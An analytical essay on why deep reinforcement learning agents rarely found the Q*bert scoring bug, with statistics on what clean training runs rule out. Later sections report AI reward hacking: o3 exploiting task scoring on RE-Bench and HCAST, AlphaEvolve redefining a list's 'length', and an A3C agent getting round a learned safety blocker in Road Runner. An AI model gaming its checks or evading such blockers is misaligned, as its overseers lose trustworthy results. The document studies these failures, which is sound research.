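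Players trained on clipped rewards also tend to stay in such loops once they find them. Toromanoff and colleagues saw a player in Bank Heist spend all of training repeatedly collecting the same bonus, which reappeared with each change of level. They found very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

A few seconds in the glitch might still have little effect on DQN's training. With the settings that Machado and colleagues list, DQN stores the last million steps and draws a batch of 32 after every four actions, so it uses each step about eight times before discarding it. Five seconds in the glitch add only about 75 steps to this memory. If Q*bert then falls off, the program corrects its predictions about 600 times using those steps and about eight million times using everything else. Half an hour in the glitch would fill 2.7% of the memory, which is much harder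 to miss. "Unrewarding" is therefore possible if the glitch always ended quickly, but unlikely if it ever lasted for minutes.

Low reward is a good explanation for why DQN might not have exploited the self-sacrifice loop, though it fits the level-end bug poorly. With clipping, luring Coily off the pyramid earns no more than changing a single cube. A player that lures one Coily off every 12 seconds gets a clipped reward only every 180 steps, for a discounted value of about 0.6. Ordinary play is worth at least ten times as much, so DQN could have found the loop many times without learning to repeat it.

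### How far ahead does a discounted player look?

A discount of 0.99, the value that Machado and colleagues used for DQN, multiplies a reward k steps away by 0.99ᵏ. With 15 steps per second, the weight falls quickly. If a player in the glitch expects future rewards worth 100, the glitch contributes this much to its predictions at earlier moments:

| Time before the glitch | Steps | Contribution |
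|---|---|---|
| Half a second | 8 | 92 |
| 5 seconds | 75 | 47 |
| 20 seconds | 300 | 5 |
| 1 minute | 900 | 0.01 |

Discounting would not stop DQN from learning the final pause and hop, because the glitch's discounted value is still high just before the last cube turns. But it gives the agent much less reason to set up the right position early in the game. The discounted value of the glitch might not make up for a few clipped rewards lost to a detour 20 seconds earlier.

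Evolution strategies avoid this problem because they use only the total score, so a move in the first second counts as much as one in the last.

Discounting matters most if the bug takes long preparation to trigger. The Freiburg network gave up three lives before finishing the pyramid, and an agent trained with discounted rewards would have little reason to learn such an opening for points that come much later. The researchers made a similar argument to The Register. That argument is much weaker if only the last few seconds before the bug matter.

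### What changes if training stops at a lost life?

DQN and two later relatives, Rainbow and IQN, ended each training episode at the first lost life, as Toromanoff and colleagues note. Since nothing after that death counts toward the episode, a DQN agent cannot learn to give up a life for a later gain, as the Freiburg agents could.

Reinforcement learning does find tricks of this kind when training continues after a death. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes a known exploit in Road Runner, where deep reinforcement learning agents kill themselves at a precise moment on Level 1. The game then makes them repeat part of that level, where they score more than they would on the harder Level 2. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to promising situations and explores from there, learned to sacrifice lives in Montezuma's Revenge to get past hazards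 or return to a room's entrance faster. The researchers responded by ending each episode at the first death.

DQN's rule of ending a training episode when a life is lost would also block the self-sacrifice loop in Q*bert if the game registers the death, but the two versions of the Freiburg paper disagree on whether it does. If the preprint by Chrabaszcz and colleagues is right that it does, each jump would end the episode and the agent would gain nothing from the loop. The game's rules suggest that the conference version is right and the death isn't registered. In that case, DQN would presumably get no signal that a life was lost and the loop would remain open to it, which makes reward clipping the more likely obstacle.

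DQN's rule matters for the level-end bug only if the three early deaths are necessary, and there is no good evidence that they are. *First return, then explore* shows that the number of lives can affect whether a level ends, because it describes a fault in the ALE version of Montezuma's Revenge that prevents a player on the last life from reaching the next level. But the original game doesn't have that fault, whereas players have triggered the Q*bert bug on a real console.

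Machado and colleagues trained DQN without the life signal, and its average of 9,876 points after 200 million frames still shows no sign of the bug, so that signal is unlikely to be the only obstacle. However, their games also used sticky actions, unlike the Freiburg ones.

### How much depends on timing?

Because the original ALE is deterministic, a player can succeed by memorizing a sequence of actions without reacting to the screen. Machado and colleagues demonstrate this with an algorithm called the Brute, which records every sequence it has tried, repeats the best one so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one.

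They then tested the Brute and DQN with sticky actions, where the game has a 25% chance on each frame of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN's barely changed.

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
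| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The idle steps at the start of the Freiburg games are a much weaker safeguard, because the games remain predictable afterwards and methods like the Brute still perform well. Machado and colleagues warn that this predictability lets players exploit bugs with "a perfectly timed sequence of actions", and name Q*bert as an example.

The warning dates from 2017, before the Freiburg preprint. A footnote credits it to a personal communication from Ziyu Wang, who led a 2016 paper on the dueling network, a DQN variant. The footnote doesn't identify the bug or the kind of player that had used it, so the warning could refer to the self-sacrifice loop. Still, it shows that reinforcement learning researchers already knew of a timing exploit in Q*bert, which makes it less likely that only an evolution strategy had found one.

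The Freiburg network appears to depend on timing too, since it triggered the bug after only some of the initial delays. A player that watched Coily and adjusted its route should be less affected by a shift in timing of a second or two.

Sticky actions would probably disrupt such a routine. Each new action has a 75% chance of taking effect immediately, so a routine with 20 changes of action would run without delay only 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰). Not every delay would ruin it, since one frame is a sixtieth of a second and may make no difference to a hop.

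The trigger must tolerate some timing error, because gsampson35 repeated it by hand on his own console, and nobody can time a whole series of hops to the exact frame. The network's route to the trigger may still be fragile.

Toromanoff and colleagues provide indirect evidence about agents trained with sticky actions. They trained Rainbow and their own extension of it this way and let games run for up to 100 hours. They noticed that the score in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender rolled over at one million, which the ALE reported as a reward of about minus one million. They do not list Q*bert among these games. An agent that stayed in the glitch for more than half an hour would pass a million points, so if the ALE's Q*bert score rolls over in the same way, their agents probably never stayed there that long.

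### Which explanation fits best?

Human experience better fits the explanation that agents rarely got near the bug than that it was hard to trigger. FujiSkunk remembered setting off the glitch by accident, and gsampson35 could repeat it once he knew the pattern, yet other experienced players had never seen it. We would expect this if the right arrangement seldom comes up in normal play but the final moves are not especially difficult. If the moves were the main obstacle, knowing the pattern would help much less.

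This evidence is limited because it comes from a few players, not all of whom could repeat the glitch. A person who knows the pattern can also aim for it, which a learning program cannot do before its first success.

The network's 22 failures show that the whole route is hard, but many of them probably happened before the network reached the point where it could trigger the bug. If the failed games averaged about 2,100 points, as estimated earlier, at most 12 of them could have included a finished first pyramid. The network therefore triggered the bug in 8 of at most 20 games in which it finished that pyramid, or at least 40%. The estimate assumes that the games with the bug all scored about the same. If it is roughly right, this network had more trouble reaching the right situation than triggering the bug from there.

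Bugs in Montezuma's Revenge show that a flaw can go unnoticed for a long time because nobody reaches it. The ALE misread scores above one million in that game too, but according to *First return, then explore*, no earlier work had scored nearly enough to notice. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports another, previously undocumented bug in a room with a torch and a rolling skull. Jumping from a rope towards the skull's platform triggers a glitch that lets the player collect rewards in an endless loop, using a key that keeps reappearing. The researchers found it with a method designed to explore widely, in a game that many groups had already studied. Neither case is direct evidence about Q*bert, but both make it reasonable to start by guessing that other agents did not reach the bug there.

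QR-DQN-1 averaged 572,510 points, although it varied single actions, as DQN does, and had no more training. Its score probably came from the level-end bug, though this is unproven. If so, an agent can find the bug with that kind of exploration and that amount of training, and the original DQN more likely missed it because of which situations its training runs happened to reach.

On balance, "unvisited" is the best explanation for the level-end bug, in the narrow sense that DQN and A3C often finished the first pyramid but rarely with Coily and Q*bert in the right positions. It is only modestly more likely than "hard", perhaps two to one. Both could also be partly true, since a somewhat difficult trigger in a rare situation would very seldom occur. "Unrewarding" is the least likely of the three.

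### The test that would decide it

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would distinguish these explanations. A researcher would use the emulator to save the game about a second before the last cube changes color, with Q*bert in the bottom row and Coily just above him. They would first need to confirm that the bug can be triggered from this position, for example by replaying the Freiburg network's moves. They would then start trained DQN and A3C players from there many times, with the players' normal exploration switched on and sticky actions switched off, and count how often the bug appears.

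A thousand starts would give a useful answer. If the bug never appeared, the 95% upper limit on the trigger rate would be about 0.3%, which would strongly favour the explanation that the bug is hard to trigger. A rate of 10% or 20% would rule that explanation out. At ten seconds per attempt, a thousand starts take less than three hours of game time, and an emulator can run much faster than the console. Training the players would take much longer, about a week per game on one graphics processor by Toromanoff and colleagues' estimate.

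Two more measurements would complete the test. Counting how often the same players reach a similar position in ordinary games would show whether they really never get there. Continuing their training from the saved position would show whether they learn to use the bug once they have met it. The saved positions should vary in where Coily stands and how many lives remain, because a single position might happen to suit one player's habits. Varying them would also settle whether the three early deaths matter.

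## What can be concluded when an optimizer does not find a flaw?

In arguments about AI risk, people usually cite the Q*bert case to show that optimizers exploit whatever the score allows, because a program trained to get points found a way that nobody had intended. The case also suggests that a flaw can survive a lot of optimization. The bug was in the cartridge for 35 years, and most of the training runs that researchers have reported on the game show no sign of it. One method's failure to find a flaw is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

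### How the catalogues list the case

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, maintains a public list called *Specification Gaming Examples*. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues use the term for behaviour that meets an objective as written but misses the outcome its designers wanted.

A copy of the list from April 2024 has two entries for Q*bert. "Qbert - million" quotes the Freiburg preprint's description of the blinking platforms. "Qbert - cliff" describes an algorithm that baits an opponent into following it off a cliff and earns enough points for an extra life each time. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had dropped that explanation in July 2018, almost six years before the date of this copy.

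Neither entry mentions the training runs that missed the bug, or the 22 games in which the successful network failed to trigger it. Such omissions are normal because people submit a case to the list when something surprising has happened. The several dozen entries range from evolved creatures that exploit errors in simulated physics to a boat that circles the same targets instead of finishing a race. They show that many kinds of optimizer exploit flaws, but they can't be used to estimate how often an optimizer misses a flaw in its task, because nobody collects those cases.

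The newest collection, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. It presents 26 accounts, 16 of them newly documented, from the work of more than 100 researchers. It mostly leaves out staged tests and concentrates on surprises that came up during other research. This makes the accounts more convincing as evidence that exploits arise without prompting, but they still aren't a sample from which anyone could calculate a rate.

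### Why the two lessons are compatible

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that what a designer calls a bug is, for the agent, part of how the environment works. An optimizer does not distinguish intended points from unintended ones. But it can only favour an exploit it has tried, and nothing guarantees that it will try every exploit in the game, so it can still miss a flaw.

According to *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019), researchers often repair a faulty score by iteration. They run the search, look at what it exploited, correct the score and run it again. In a simulation, this takes little beyond time and effort. However, it only repairs flaws that the search has revealed. The process ends when a run reveals no flaws, which can happen either because none remain or because the search missed one.

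*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language model training, where new exploits tend to appear after each fix in areas nobody was monitoring.

### What n clean runs rule out

Suppose that each training run has the same chance p of finding a particular flaw and that the runs are independent. All n runs then miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p, we look for the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

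(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n · log(1 − p) = −3.0

When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean runs | 3/n | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The Freiburg study included three OpenAI ES runs on Q*bert. If none of n independent runs finds a flaw, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on p, the chance that a single run finds it, at about 3/n. This approximation fails for three runs because it requires p to be small. The exact bound is about 63%, which still rules out very little.

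Fifty is the number of A3C runs that Mnih and colleagues carried out on Q*bert. If all of them missed the bug, the bound is 5.8%. (The two-sided interval given earlier for the same runs reached 7%, because it allows only 2.5% for error on that side.)

A thousand runs without finding the flaw would be strong evidence about one method, but they would take a lot of computing time. Even lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 such runs, which at ten hours each would have occupied the Freiburg group's 400 processors for about 125 days.

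The bound applies only to the chance that one more run of the same method, with the same settings and amount of training, would find the flaw. It is not the probability that the flaw exists. A small chance per run can also add up. If p is exactly 0.3%, another 1,000 runs have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, even though the first 1,000 missed it.

### When every run has the same blind spot

The calculation assumes that each run is a new chance to find the flaw. If something about the method keeps every run from finding it, a thousand failed runs provide no more evidence than one. Reward clipping could have this effect for an exploit that gives points in rare, large amounts, and so could ending each training game at the first lost life.

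*Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* shows how large the effect can be, because the researchers knew where the bugs were, having planted two in CartPole and four in Ms. Pac-Man. The bugs simulated sudden drops in frame rate, and an agent only had to enter a marked place to find one.

The researchers compared three kinds of agent. The ordinary agent learned from the game's own rewards, such as one point for each dot eaten. The RELINE agent, named after the researchers' method, received the same rewards plus 50 points for each bug it found. The third agent moved at random. The researchers trained ten models of each learning agent, and each model played 1,000 games. The random agent also played ten sets of 1,000 games.

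The table shows the average number of games per 1,000 in which an agent found the bugs.

| Bugs found in one game | RELINE | Ordinary | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, at least one | 971 | 700 | 24 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, all four | 879 | 25 | 1 |
| CartPole, at least one | 965 | 715 | 12 |
| CartPole, both | 102 | 5 | 0 |

In CartPole, the random agent reached both bugs in practically none of its 10,000 games. By the rule of three, 10,000 games with no bug found would put the chance per game below 0.03%. That bound would apply only to the random agent. Treating it as a fact about the game would be very misleading, since RELINE found both bugs in about one game in ten.

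Learning to play well made the ordinary agent much better at finding bugs, though still not thorough. It usually found one of the four Ms. Pac-Man bugs, but it found all four in only 2.5% of games. Changing the reward raised that figure to 88%.

The results also show that a thousand games by one network aren't a thousand independent tries. RELINE's average of 102 in 1,000 CartPole games comes from ten models with a median of 47 and a standard deviation of 177. If every model had the same 10.2% chance per game, the standard deviation would be only about 10. The models had clearly learned different behavior, and each set of 1,000 games mostly measured the behavior of one model. For a question about the training method, the sample size is therefore the number of training runs, which here is ten.

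The researchers rewarded RELINE for reaching places they had already marked, which can't be done when searching for unknown flaws. To address this, they used a third game, the kart racer SuperTuxKart, where they planted no flaws and rewarded the agent whenever the game took unusually long to draw its frames. In 1,000 races, RELINE found 173 slow points, the ordinary agent 33 and the random agent 90. The random agent could not get far along the track, but it found almost three times as many slow points as the agent that had learned to race. Which parts of a game an agent tests depends on how it plays, and a better player doesn't necessarily test more of them.

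### How much a second method adds

A simple calculation shows what a possible blind spot does to the value of clean runs. Let q be the probability, before any testing, that a flaw exists. If it does exist, let b be the probability that the method can't find it at all, and otherwise let each run find it with probability d. The chance that n runs all miss an existing flaw is

m = b + (1 − b)(1 − d)ⁿ

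By Bayes' rule, the probability that the flaw exists after n clean runs is

qm / (qm + 1 − q)

The next table uses made-up values: q is 50% and d is 5%.

| Clean runs | Flaw still there, no blind spot possible | Flaw still there, 20% chance of a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 47% |
| 50 | 7% | 21% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 17% |

The blind spot hardly matters after three runs, which provide little evidence anyway, but after a thousand runs it accounts for all the remaining uncertainty. Because of it, the probability in the last column never falls below about 17%, however many runs the researchers add.

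Testing with a second method can lower the probability further. If the second method has an independent 20% chance of a blind spot, 1,000 clean runs of each method bring the probability down to about 4%. The benefit is smaller if the two methods are similar, because they may miss the same things. DQN and A3C both use discounting and noise in single actions, so two clean results from them are weaker evidence than two from methods that explore in unrelated ways.

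In practice nobody knows b, but a team can estimate it by hiding several kinds of flaws in a game and counting the ones a method never reaches. The estimate will be off if flaws that nobody thought of are harder to reach than the planted ones.

### A flaw that deep reinforcement learning found twice

Deep reinforcement learning can find exploits, and Road Runner is the clearest example. Researchers have known since at least 2016 that agents playing this game learn to die at a precise moment so they can replay the easier Level 1 for more points.

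*Trial without Error* describes an attempt to stop an A3C agent from losing lives on Level 1. A person watched the agent for four and a half hours and blocked every action that was about to lose it a life. A neural network trained on those decisions then took over.

With the blocking network in place, deaths were rare at first. After about 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The network did not block this, presumably because Road Runner looked different there than in the network's training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no blocker.

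If the researchers had stopped after ten million frames, they would not have found that the blocker did not work. They spent twenty minutes correcting mistakes in the training examples and retrained it, which cut deaths from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001 but did not eliminate them.

In Road Runner, A3C learned an exploit that involves giving up a life, and found another version when the researchers blocked the usual one. A general inability to learn exploits therefore doesn't explain why A3C missed the Q*bert bug. The Road Runner exploit is close to ordinary play, since an untrained agent dies constantly and only has to learn that some deaths lead to higher scores than others.

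### A loop that went undocumented until 2026

Montezuma's Revenge is the opposite case. Researchers have used it for years as a standard test of exploration, and *Specification Gaming Examples* lists an exploit from 2019 in which the agent stays in the treasure room at the end of a level and collects points without limit. Yet another loop remained undocumented until 2026, when *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* described how a player in the room with the rolling skull can repeatedly trade a reappearing key for a reward.

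The search that found the flaw runs many copies of the game in parallel and takes a few random steps in each. When a copy dies, the program replaces it with a duplicate of the highest-scoring copy, breaking ties by choosing the least familiar situation. Unlike DQN and A3C, the search does not train a network to learn a policy at this stage. The researchers ran 100 of these searches on the game, each for 400 million frames.

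The room with the skull occurs in every level, so agents could come near the bug without getting far into the game. To trigger it, they had to enter the room with a key and make an odd jump.

When researchers report only a final score, a flaw can go undocumented even after an agent has used it. Earlier agents may therefore have collected this reward without anyone noticing, just as the very high Q*bert scores of later DQN variants appeared without an explanation.

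The 2026 researchers noticed the loop because it trapped their search in one level, and they added a check that treats any copy using it as dead. For the older treasure-room exploit, they discard any test game with thirty consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points. Such a rule catches an exploit that someone has already described. The treasure-room exploit was discovered in 2019, but nobody documented the other loop until 2026.

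### Do old games say anything about current systems?

One could object that Atari games are a poor guide to current AI. The Freiburg network had six joystick actions and could change its score only by playing, whereas an agent built on a language model can write programs, open files and sometimes read the code that grades its work.

But these differences give an agent more ways to exploit a faulty score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* predicted in 2016 that such exploits would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, for the same reason that longer programs contain more bugs.

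AlphaEvolve, a modern relative of the Freiburg method, fits this prediction. It uses a language model to rewrite computer programs and an evolutionary search to keep the versions that score best. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) calls reward hacking a frequent failure in its experiments. One user reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. The AlphaEvolve team gave a separate AI reviewer a description of common tricks. The reviewer caught many of them before a search began, but new ones still emerged regularly during searches.

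METR, an organization that tests AI models, measured how often OpenAI's model o3 exploited flaws in the scoring of its tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 did so in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR thought the rate was probably higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function there. At the RE-Bench rate of 30%, three runs would show no exploit about a third of the time, and at the HCAST rate of 0.7%, fifty runs would show none 69% of the time.
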